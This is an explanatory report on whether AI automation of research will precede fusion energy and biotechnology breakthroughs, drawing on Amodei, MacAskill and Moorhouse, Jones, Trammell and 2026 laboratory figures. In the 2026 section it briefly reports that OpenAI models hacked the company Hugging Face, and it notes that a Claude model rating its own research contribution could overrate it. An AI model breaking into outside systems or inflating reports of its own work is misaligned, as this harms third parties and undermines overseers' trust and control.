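# Which Comes First: AI-Driven Science, or Breakthroughs in Energy and Biotechnology?

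## What it means for one technology to come first

Many people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up scientific research disagree about the order in which results will arrive. AI might take over most research first and then deliver new energy sources and medicines within a few years. Experiments, clinical trials and construction might instead hold energy and medicine back for decades, however capable AI becomes. AI itself might also be delayed, because it needs power stations and chip factories that people must first build.

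The order in which technologies arrive affects what people should prepare for. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares several paths. On one path, AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI at a rapidly rising pace. Governments and companies then face extremely powerful AI with roughly the institutions they have now. On another, AI spreads through the economy first. Research speeds up in every field but still needs people, and societies get used to absorbing new technology before the explosion starts. Forethought would prepare for the sudden path by getting ready to automate safety research, and for the gradual one by building legal and technical rules for AI agents of about human ability. It considers knowing the order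 at least as useful for such decisions as knowing when advanced AI will arrive, but says it is more confident that the question is important than it is in its own tentative answers.

The order also matters for forecasting. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a self-described speculative brainstorm, lists developments that might precede artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. They include cheap fusion power and genetic changes to human abilities. Kokotajlo and a colleague also made a button that generated a random future from probabilities the reader typed in. It ignored correlations between events, so readers had to correct by hand the futures that made no sense. Separate dates for fusion, a cure for cancer and AGI also ignore these correlations unless the forecaster says what each date assumes about the others. Someone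 who expects commercial fusion in 2045 may be assuming a world without AGI, and might name a much earlier year if AGI came first. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event given that another has happened.

### Demonstration, first product and wide use

A breakthrough has at least three dates. The first is the demonstration, when somebody shows that it works, perhaps only once and at great expense. The second is the first product, when a customer can buy it or a patient can get it outside a trial. The third is the start of wide use, when enough people rely on it to change a large total, such as a country's electricity supply or its deaths from a disease.

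Fusion shows how far apart these dates can lie. It releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a small cylinder that turns their light into x-rays, which crush a peppercorn-sized capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. On 5 December 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules. The US Department of Energy called this "scientific energy breakeven", meaning that fusion released more energy than the lasers delivered to the target (*DOE National Laboratory Makes History by Achieving Fusion Ignition*, 2022).

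The wording matters because the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022). The target gain, which is the fusion energy divided by the laser energy, was about 1.5, while the facility gain, which divides by the grid energy instead, was about 0.01. Michael Campbell, who led NIF's construction until 1999, estimated a gain of around 10 for the same shot by counting only the roughly 0.25 megajoules that reached the capsule.

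Even the date of the laboratory demonstration of fusion depends on the test. A NIF shot in August 2021 yielded 1.35 megajoules, less than the lasers had delivered. *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026), a physics paper, nonetheless dates ignition to that shot because the fuel met the Lawson criterion, meaning that the fusion reactions supplied the heat that kept fusion going. If the test is whether fusion yields more energy than the lasers deliver, the date is 2022.

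Neither year shows when customers can expect fusion power. A laser-fusion plant would need mass-produced capsules, lasers that fire continually and a way to breed tritium. AIP's *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (2022) reported that Kim Budil, Livermore's director, guessed in December 2022 that a few decades of research could enable engineers to build one. NIF has improved a good deal since then, producing 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy in April 2025, a target gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). If the lasers still drew 300 megajoules, the facility got back less than 3 percent of the energy it used. *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), from the European Union's fusion body, Fusion for Energy, found that no fusion device yet combined the performance, duration and repeatability needed for practical electricity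 generation.

Whether fusion will come before AI can do most research depends on the stage of fusion. The demonstration came first, in December 2022, when no AI could do most research. The first fusion product may or may not come before such AI. Two forecasters who seem to disagree about fusion and AI may have different stages in mind.

### Milestones in the three fields

"AI", "energy" and "biotechnology" each cover achievements of very different difficulty, so stages alone are not enough to compare the fields. A short list of milestones for each field, ordered by difficulty, makes comparison possible.

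| Field | Lower rung | Middle rung | Upper rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI assists researchers | AI automates AI research | AI automates most desk research |
| Energy | Net electricity from fusion | First commercial fusion plant | A tenth of world energy from fusion |
| Biotechnology | An approved drug designed with AI | A cure for a major disease | Slowed human ageing |

The AI ladder measures research automation, which is the share of research tasks previously done by people that AI now does. On the lower rung, AI does parts of the work while people still direct it. The middle rung concerns only AI research and development, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes as discovering and implementing improvements to AI capabilities. This field has its own rung because better AI could do more of the research that produces better AI, and METR lists such automation as something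 that might bring AGI sooner. The upper rung is desk research, which covers everything a scientist can do at a computer, including reading, mathematics, programming, simulation and the design of experiments.

AGI sits near that upper rung, though where depends on the definition. METR uses the term for AI that can do nearly all work not requiring a body as well as an expert would, including difficult projects that last months. An AI could automate most desk research and still fall short of this definition if it did poorly at, say, law or management. An AGI in METR's sense could also plan an experiment but still need people or robots to carry it out. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky chose a target closer to this report's subject, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA. A forecast date for AGI means little unless the forecaster specifies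 which of these targets it refers to.

The lowest rung of the energy ladder is net electricity, which means that a plant sends out more electricity than it draws. NIF's record shots fall below this rung because NIF generates no electricity. The middle rung is a first product. The top rung is wide use, which would require building a fleet of plants, and the construction and component manufacturing would continue long after the physicists had finished.

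The biotechnology milestones differ more from one another. An approved drug is by definition a first product, and regulators record the date of its approval. A cure for a major disease could count from the trial that demonstrates it, from its approval, or from the year in which most patients receive it. Slowed ageing is the hardest of the nine milestones to assign a date to, because researchers would have to follow people for many years to show that they age more slowly, unless everyone agrees to accept an earlier measurement in the body as a substitute.

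A comparison between fields has to specify both the rung of the AI ladder and the stage of the other technology. AI trivially comes first if AI that assists researchers is compared with an energy technology that supplies a tenth of the world's energy. The interesting disputes are about whether AI will reach the middle and upper rungs before energy and biotechnology reach first products and wide use.

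### Order, necessity and speeding up

People who say "AI first" or "energy first" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The weakest claim is that A arrives before B. Laser fusion reached breakeven before magnetic fusion, which holds hot fuel in place with magnetic fields. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a blog post for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Shankland (2026) wrote that only one machine in the world had achieved net fusion energy as of August 2026. The company hopes its own magnetic machine will be next. But the development of magnetic fusion never depended on laser fusion reaching breakeven. AIP reported in 2022 a general belief that magnetic fusion had the easier path to practical power, so it may well lead to a product before laser fusion does.

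Saying that A is necessary for B is a much stronger claim, because it means B cannot happen without A. For example, a laser-fusion plant needs high target gain. NIF's lasers turned 300 megajoules of electricity into 2.05 megajoules of light. At that efficiency, a shot needs a target gain of about 146 just to return the energy drawn, before any loss in turning heat into electricity. Budil noted that NIF rests on 1980s laser technology, and better lasers would greatly lower the required gain. But it would always stay above 1, because every laser wastes some power. An advance in one field can also be necessary for an advance in another. Kokotajlo imagined researchers who understand how to build AGI before the hardware for it exists. In that case, AGI could not be built until the chips existed, whatever progress was made in software.

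The third claim is that A speeds B. An enabling advance in one field makes research or production in another faster or cheaper. In fusion, for example, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and two partner laboratories are developing the Multi-Agent Design Assistant, an AI tool for designing fusion targets. In a demonstration Livermore describes, a human designer gave the tool a hand-drawn capsule and a request in ordinary language. The tool wrote the full input for a physics simulation, ran thousands of simulations with varied capsule shapes, and arrived at a new design. Livermore does not report how much time this saved, and the new design may not produce a better shot in an actual experiment. Still, the tool plainly helps fusion research without being necessary for ignition, which Livermore's scientists reached years before they reported the tool.

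A breakthrough in energy or biotechnology can also speed up AI, and the size of that effect matters as much as its direction. Cheap fusion power would lower the cost of running AI, but perhaps not by much. Kokotajlo's impression in 2020 was that energy, raw materials and unskilled labour together made up less than half the cost of computing. If so, making all three free would cut the price by less than half. He warned that the cost structure might change, and six years later his guess needs checking against current data centres. It also covers only prices, and a data centre can't run without a grid connection, however cheap electricity is elsewhere. Energy could therefore be a strict requirement for AI even if making it cheaper does little to speed AI up.

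How much one advance speeds another usually depends on bottlenecks, which are steps that limit the whole process however fast the other steps become. NIF has one now because the optical modules at the edge of its target chamber have worn over 20 years. While crews refurbish them, the laboratory has cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules as a precaution. Using AI to design capsules faster would not remove this limit, because the optics would still need repair.

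Suppose a project takes ten years, four of them at the desk and six in building and testing, and AI makes the desk work ten times faster. The desk work then takes 0.4 years and the whole project 6.4, a project speed-up of about 1.6. A claim that AI will make science "ten times faster" can therefore be true of tasks but badly wrong about projects. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would still take six years, a speed-up of about 1.7. Some of the remaining time may be fixed, meaning that no amount of thought can shorten it, as when researchers wait to see whether patients survive. Any work that more money, more robots or a better plan could compress is only a bottleneck for now. The speed-up for a whole field is different again, since AI might let scientists run many more projects at once or drop the hopeless ones sooner.

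### Four positions on the order

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are fundamentally about how technological change works, more than about the technologies themselves. This describes the dispute over which technology comes first fairly well. People can agree on what desk work AI will be able to do and still disagree about which steps will take a fixed amount of time and which will get faster.

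Those who put AI first expect it to automate research and then bring breakthroughs in energy and medicine within years. Others think experiments, trials, approvals and construction limit the pace, so that even with very capable AI, such breakthroughs would be decades from wide use. A third group argues that energy supply and physical capacity, including chip factories, must grow before AI can advance much further. A fourth group, including Forethought, thinks funders and governments can partly choose the order, and one version of this view would put biotechnology first.

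## The view that AI comes first and other fields follow within years

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for AI coming first in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His company sells the technology he describes, so his reasoning deserves checking. He assumes that "powerful AI" arrives and describes what would happen in the following five to ten years. All his dates therefore depend on when it arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026.

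Amodei defines powerful AI as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and engineering. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and it can work for weeks on a task without help. It has no body, but it can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeated the definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. This is at least the top rung of the AI ladder, because such a system could do nearly all desk research better than the best people. His timeline starts only when such a system exists, not when AI can assist researchers or lead some of their work.

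### What would limit it

Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world in days. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output, and he wants to ask similarly how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. The Northwestern economist Jones opens a paper on AI's effects with this passage.

Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence could achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments cannot start until an earlier one has finished. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even enormous computing power would let us predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments restrict what an AI could do without harming people. Finally, physical laws impose limits, such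 as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

He expects most of these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less over time, although physical laws will always apply. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or improve the science so that trials become cheaper or less necessary.

A more radical objection is that intelligence has diminishing returns. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further work hardly improves it. This is an argument against the idea that a sufficiently clever AI could replace every experiment with reasoning. It is a weaker argument against Amodei's case, which mostly requires AI about as good as the best scientists, in very large numbers and running fast.

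### Biology in five to ten years

Amodei, a former biologist, thinks a few enabling advances drive most progress in biology. His examples include gene sequencing, new kinds of microscope and CRISPR, a method for editing genes in living organisms. He guesses that such advances come about once a year, and that AI could make them at least ten times as frequent. Ten times the usual rate for five to ten years would give 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

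Amodei bases the tenfold figure on how past discoveries were made. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. A few researchers have each made several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill mattered more than lucky search. Many of the projects were small or neglected. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. Amodei keeps his estimate near ten because some discoveries have to come in sequence, and researchers must repeat experiments a minimum number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. He is open to a thousand years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year.

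It is easier to see in hindsight that CRISPR could have been discovered sooner than to estimate how many similar discoveries could be made now. Repeated success may also reflect more than skill, since successful scientists attract money and students. The evidence suggests that talent is scarce in biology, but it does not establish a factor of ten, which Amodei presents as a guess.

Amodei argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from drugs that barely work, because researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months. If a very effective drug took about a year from start to finish and researchers ran many trials in parallel, they could make several attempts in a decade. Amodei thinks progress on ageing may depend on finding reliable measurements in the body, and he concedes that scientists could double the human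 lifespan within the period without yet knowing that they had.

His predictions go well beyond demonstrations to include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, and reductions of 95 percent or more in cancer cases and deaths. He also considers five to ten years after powerful AI arrives a reasonable time for perhaps half of AI's health benefits to reach even the poorest countries.

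Amodei offers no such timetable for energy. The essay names energy among AI's many applications and expects AI to improve clean energy technology, but it does not discuss fusion or the electricity that a country of geniuses would consume. It cites nuclear power as a technology that works but that regulation and misplaced fears have held back. By contrast, he expects medicine to spread quickly because people generally use drugs once they have been developed. That gives no reason to expect the same of power stations, so the essay supports "AI, then biotechnology" much better than "AI, then energy".

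### A century in a decade

Others make the claim about technology as a whole. Karnofsky made an early version of it. He chose to forecast PASTA, the automation of science, because AI that could do everything researchers do might bring about explosive progress, whether or not it resembled a human mind. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) quantified a similar idea and concluded that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

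They start from the growth rate of human research effort, which is about 4 percent a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would be needed to make the same contribution. On their 2025 estimates, efficiency improvements each year let companies run ten times as many equally capable AIs on the same computing power, while the computing power available for running them grows 2.5-fold. Together, these make AI research effort grow about 25-fold a year.

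MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as 600 times faster than human growth, because an increase of 2,400 percent is 600 times an increase of 4 percent. Measured by doubling times, AI effort would grow roughly 80 times faster, doubling about every two and a half months while human effort doubles about every 18 years. By either measure, AI effort would far exceed human effort soon after catching up with it.

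Until AI can do every essential part of research, more copies of it will help only with the parts it can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that AI systems will collectively do almost all the cognitive work in research within two decades, and plausible that they will within one. After that, total research effort would grow as fast as AI effort.

They estimate how much technological progress research effort produces using a standard economic model with two kinds of diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and each researcher contributes less when more of them work at the same time. They calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold, or nearly double every year.

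A rough calculation shows why doubling is about right. If we ignore the second kind of diminishing returns, progress in such a model depends on the total effort people and machines have put in. A century of research growing at 4 percent a year adds up to about 1,300 times the first year's effort, while a decade in which effort doubles every year adds up to about 1,500 times.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then compare this requirement with two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human research effort.

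| Yearly growth after AI matches human research effort | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running AI | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over the decade | 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

Even the model's conservative scenario produces as much progress as would take more than 300 years at current rates. That scenario excludes runaway improvement of AI by AI and assumes that power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing.

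The model leaves out experiments and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these would slow progress, but argue that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most useful experiments and analysing the data. To be cautious, they multiply the required growth in effort by ten, to about 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the growth in the conservative scenario. But the factor of ten is an assumption, and more thinking would not shorten experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

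They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of it even if medicine made no progress. This defends their conclusion but makes it much less useful for predicting the order of breakthroughs, because the world could make a century of progress in a decade without curing a major disease or opening a fusion plant. For factories and power plants, they rely on a further step, an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots.

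### Why AI research might be automated first

People who hold this view usually expect AI to take over AI research before it takes over biology or engineering. Most AI research happens on computers, so an AI can do it without physical labor. For example, a model can write a training program, run it and read the score. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AI researchers often wait days for an experiment to finish. That is still faster than an animal study, which can take months. Amodei, who has worked in both AI and biology, observes that artificial neural networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, since brain experiments often require cutting into an animal.

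Quick feedback also makes skill easier to measure and train. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report, describes CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI gets a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is easier than coming up with the idea for it, but researchers need both skills.

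An AI laboratory that builds a better research assistant can also use it the same day, without needing a regulator's approval or a buyer. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

If AI research came first, it might speed itself up. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a loop in which AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of computers. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, who find further improvements. But ideas also get harder to find, so whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

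Forethought illustrates this with AIs that each write one paper a month, starting with a single AI. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and the doubling after that takes four and a half. Progress continues but slows. If the next doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Progress would then become infinite after eight months, so it would have to hit some physical limit first.

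In the general version, *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Forethought cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, with a median of 1.4 for image recognition and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Each doubling would take about 18 percent less time than the last at 1.4 and 19 percent more at 0.8, so the range includes both acceleration and slowdown. The estimates use the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort.

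Two obstacles remain even if *r* is high enough. A fixed stock of computers can run only so many experiments, and training a new model can take months. Forethought replies that better algorithms have made both experiments and training more efficient and could continue to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. Amodei expects AI to improve AI but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit it. The loop would bring powerful AI sooner, but his forecast for biology does not depend on it.

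### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Laboratories now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure is based on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below that, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at one of these two levels, and none was fully autonomous.

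Claude also produced the ratings. In *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the result, and outsiders cannot yet repeat the analysis.

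Even if accurate, the 26 percent figure would measure how much research is automated, not how much faster it goes. If the figure refers to working time, and Claude did that share instantly while everything else went on as before, the work would go only about 1.35 times faster. The effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since people must check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

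OpenAI made a similar claim in a September post, *Research acceleration*, saying that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Ghaffary noted in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had also paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the company Hugging Face. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast explicitly assumes that nobody agrees to slow down, but by September the heads of both laboratories were calling for a slower pace.

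Estimates of the actual speed-up are lower than the headline percentages might suggest. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace. In November 2026, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) relayed METR's estimate in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Anthropic maintained that it had not crossed its own threshold for automated research, which Mowshowitz disputes. A 1.9-fold speed-up is large for a company and very close to a doubling, but far below the tenfold rate that Amodei predicts for biology.

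Nobody has good independent data on how much AI speeds up research. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys, because people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. But METR also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, so the weakness of the data doesn't only favour sceptics.

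The newest results outside AI research fit the expectation that AI will speed up desk work before laboratory work. Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its latest model solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Neither task needed a laboratory. Anthropic also says that speeding up laboratory research depends on AI being able to act in the physical world. Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, alongside the company's claims of progress in controlling robots.

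### Whether more researchers mean faster progress

The argument assumes that a vast number of AI researchers would produce much faster progress. Trammell (2026) questions this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A laboratory that doubles its researchers may get the same paper twice, which adds almost nothing, whereas a factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many goods.

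Standard models already account for some duplicated research. If duplication were so bad that doubling the number of researchers raised the rate of progress by only 41 percent, a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 25,000-fold. That is far below the ten-million-fold growth in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario.

Trammell objects that these models allow progress at any speed, given enough researchers. He gives the example of a team trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would need to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. There is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises with "parallelization technology", such as a simulator that lets engineers test many changes side by side, or software that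 coordinates teams of AI agents.

The pace of progress after automation depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with growth in the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without ever causing an explosion. Trammell thinks an explosion remains probable but that the usual evidence cannot show when it would happen.

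Trammell also supplies part of the best reply. AI researchers can become smarter as well as more numerous. New copies start with everything the old ones know, and they can share code and results without years of training, so switching from people to machines might sharply raise the limit on research progress all at once. For now, the copies are too similar to one another. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

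The rest of the reply comes from Amodei's point that many discoveries in biology are independent. A thousand teams working on a thousand different diseases need little coordination and seldom duplicate each other's work. Working in parallel suits medicine better than AI research, where each generation of models builds on the last, but it doesn't shorten any single project.

By MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious estimate, research effort would have to grow 10,000-fold over a decade. To meet that requirement, the number of AI agents that can usefully do research at the same time would have to multiply by about 2.5 each year. Nobody knows whether it can grow that fast. To test this, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period, and recording when extra agents begin to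 repeat each other's work.

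## The view that experiments and approvals set the pace

Trammell worries that a vast number of AI researchers might get in each other's way. Other critics of the AI-first view doubt that even numerous, brilliant and well-coordinated AI researchers would make medicine or energy move much faster, because so much of the time in those fields goes to growing cells, building prototypes, following patients and waiting for approval. They expect AI to transform fields that consist mostly of thinking, such as mathematics and software, long before it transforms experimental ones.

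### Research as a list of tasks

Jones (2025) gives this view a mathematical form in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He treats research as a list of tasks, such as choosing a question, designing a molecule, running a test and writing up the result. People can do all of them and machines can do some. Machines here include AI as well as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. A laboratory with a fixed budget, facing fixed wages and prices, divides its money between people and machines to make the fastest progress it can.

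How much AI helps then depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and a parameter, θ (theta), that measures how much slow tasks hold back the whole project. θ determines the kind of average used to combine the tasks' speeds. Suppose a project consists of two equally important tasks, each running at speed 1, and a machine makes one infinitely fast. With an ordinary average (θ = 1), the project also becomes infinitely fast, but with a harmonic mean (θ = −1), its speed only doubles. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the project's speed approaches that of its slowest task, so the gain shrinks to nothing.

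Jones asks how much faster a field would go if AI became infinitely good at every task that machines do. For negative θ, the answer is:

speed-up = (ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here *s* is the share of research spending that went to machines before AI improved, and ρ (rho) is the fraction of people's current tasks that would still need people. So ρ is 1 if AI takes over none of those tasks and 0.1 if it takes over nine tenths of them. The number *b* converts θ into an exponent. The speed-up is for the whole field, measured as progress per year for the same money.

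Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD figures, so Jones usually sets *s* to 1/3. With θ at −1, *b* is 1/2 and the exponent is −2, which reduces the formula to 1 ÷ (2ρ/3)². If AI takes over no further human tasks, this gives 1 ÷ (2/3)², so the field moves 2.25 times faster. If AI takes over a quarter of them, 2ρ/3 is 1/2 and the field moves 4 times faster. If it takes over nine tenths, 2ρ/3 is 1/15 and the field moves 225 times faster. For a tenfold gain, ρ has to fall to about 0.47, so AI would have to take over roughly half of what people now do, however good it was at the rest.

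The square comes from two separate gains. Before AI improves, machine tasks take a third of the budget and, with a harmonic mean, cause a third of the delay. Making them instant and free removes that delay, which speeds progress up 1.5 times. It also frees a third of the budget for the remaining tasks, which speeds progress up another 1.5 times. In the case with nine tenths automated, the tasks left to people used to take a fifteenth of the budget. They now get all of it and are the only source of delay, so the gain is 15 × 15.

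The results depend heavily on θ. In the table, the speed-ups for θ = −1 are Jones's own, and the other columns come from putting different values into his formula.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | θ = −1/2 | θ = −1 | θ near minus infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 times | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| A quarter | 8 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| Nine tenths | 3,375 times | 225 times | 15 times |
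| Share needed for a tenfold gain | 30% | 53% | 85% |

The model supports the claim that AI which does most tasks fairly well achieves much more than AI which does a minority of tasks superbly. It doesn't support the broader claim that bottlenecks always prevent large gains from AI, because even in the harshest case, automating nine tenths of human tasks makes a field 15 times faster. Jones finds that for a field to go ten times faster, machines would need to become only about ten times as productive if AI took over 80 percent of people's tasks, but about a hundred times as productive if it took over 60 percent.

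Amodei expects AI to make biology at least ten times faster. Jones replies that if θ is −1, a "country of geniuses" could not do this if more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer. But the AI Amodei describes can also direct robots and laboratory equipment, so a physical task may not need a person. They could settle much of their disagreement by listing what biologists do and estimating how much of it AI and the machines it controls could take over.

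For the headline numbers, Jones makes the generous assumption that AI can make every machine infinitely productive, including microscopes and accelerators. If AI accounts for only half of the machine tasks and the rest stay as they are, infinite intelligence with no further automation gives a speed-up of 1.44 instead of 2.25. Jones does not combine this restriction with the automation of human tasks, but the same arithmetic applies. With nine tenths of human tasks automated, the speed-up drops from 225 to about 18. Automating every human task would give 36, and a tenfold gain would require AI to take over 78 percent of human tasks, up from 53. Expensive equipment therefore matters a great deal in fields such as particle physics, even if AI does all the work of human researchers.

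### How good is the evidence on bottlenecks?

Jones takes θ = −1 from a study he published with Ahmadpoor in 2019. They estimated θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields from how results varied with the inputs. Every estimate was below zero, and the median was about −1.

The inputs they varied were people. Jones says the same analytical principles apply to machines, but that is a large extrapolation. Differences between human researchers are small compared with the change when a step suddenly becomes a million times faster or disappears. An AI might also reorganise a project to avoid a slow step, whereas the model keeps the list of tasks fixed.

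Jones has other reasons for thinking that θ is low. A computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, greatly improved one important part of drug design without speeding up the whole process much. Computing also transformed key tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important work there, perhaps partly because new tools create new tasks.

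These examples are good evidence that bottlenecks exist but poor evidence for any particular value of θ. When machines become infinitely good at what they already do, the table gives 2.25 times for θ = −1 and 3.4 times for θ = −1/2, and nobody could tell from economic history which is right. The evidence is weakest where the forecasts differ most, which is when nine tenths of human tasks are automated and the same two values give 225 and 3,375 times.

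Jones suggests measuring θ more directly by taking a test that breaks research into small pieces, improving only some of them, and recording how the final result changes. His example is PaperBench, in which AI tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and the work is divided into 8,316 parts that can be graded separately. That would give a value for machine learning, but a value for cancer research would require slower and more expensive experiments on how cancer laboratories work.

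The formula also covers only the initial speed-up. Jones thinks a surge in AI would probably raise growth more at first than in the long run, because ideas tend to get harder to find. He does not consider a modest gain disappointing. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would rise about 50-fold over 150 years.

### More results or earlier results

Jones's speed-up measures how much progress a field makes each year, not how long people wait for a given result. Suppose a field starts ten projects a year, each of which delivers a product after twelve years, and AI then lets it start a hundred a year. The field will eventually deliver ten times as many products a year, but because each project still takes twelve years, it will deliver the same number as before for the first twelve years.

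The delay follows a simpler formula than Jones's:

new duration = fixed time + compressible time ÷ speed-up

The speed-up here applies only to the compressible tasks. Suppose a project takes 12 years, including a fixed 7-year wait for patients' outcomes. If AI does the other 5 years' work ten times faster, the project takes 7.5 years. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would take 7 years, only six months less, so the speed-up for the whole project can't exceed 12 ÷ 7, or about 1.7.

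This is also why the pace of a field can mislead people who use Jones's model. The speed-up of 225 depends on the assumption that fifteen times as much money buys fifteen times as much of each remaining task. This is plausible for work such as preparing samples, since a laboratory can hire more technicians. It makes no sense for waiting, because hiring more doctors does not shorten the five years it takes to learn whether a patient survives that long.

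Waits add up when projects depend on one another. If a cure needs three such projects, each building on the results of the last, work that would have taken 36 years would still take at least 21. Someone who believes this can consistently expect AGI soon and a cure decades later. The argument depends on the assumption that the projects must happen in sequence, which Amodei disputes for many discoveries in biology.

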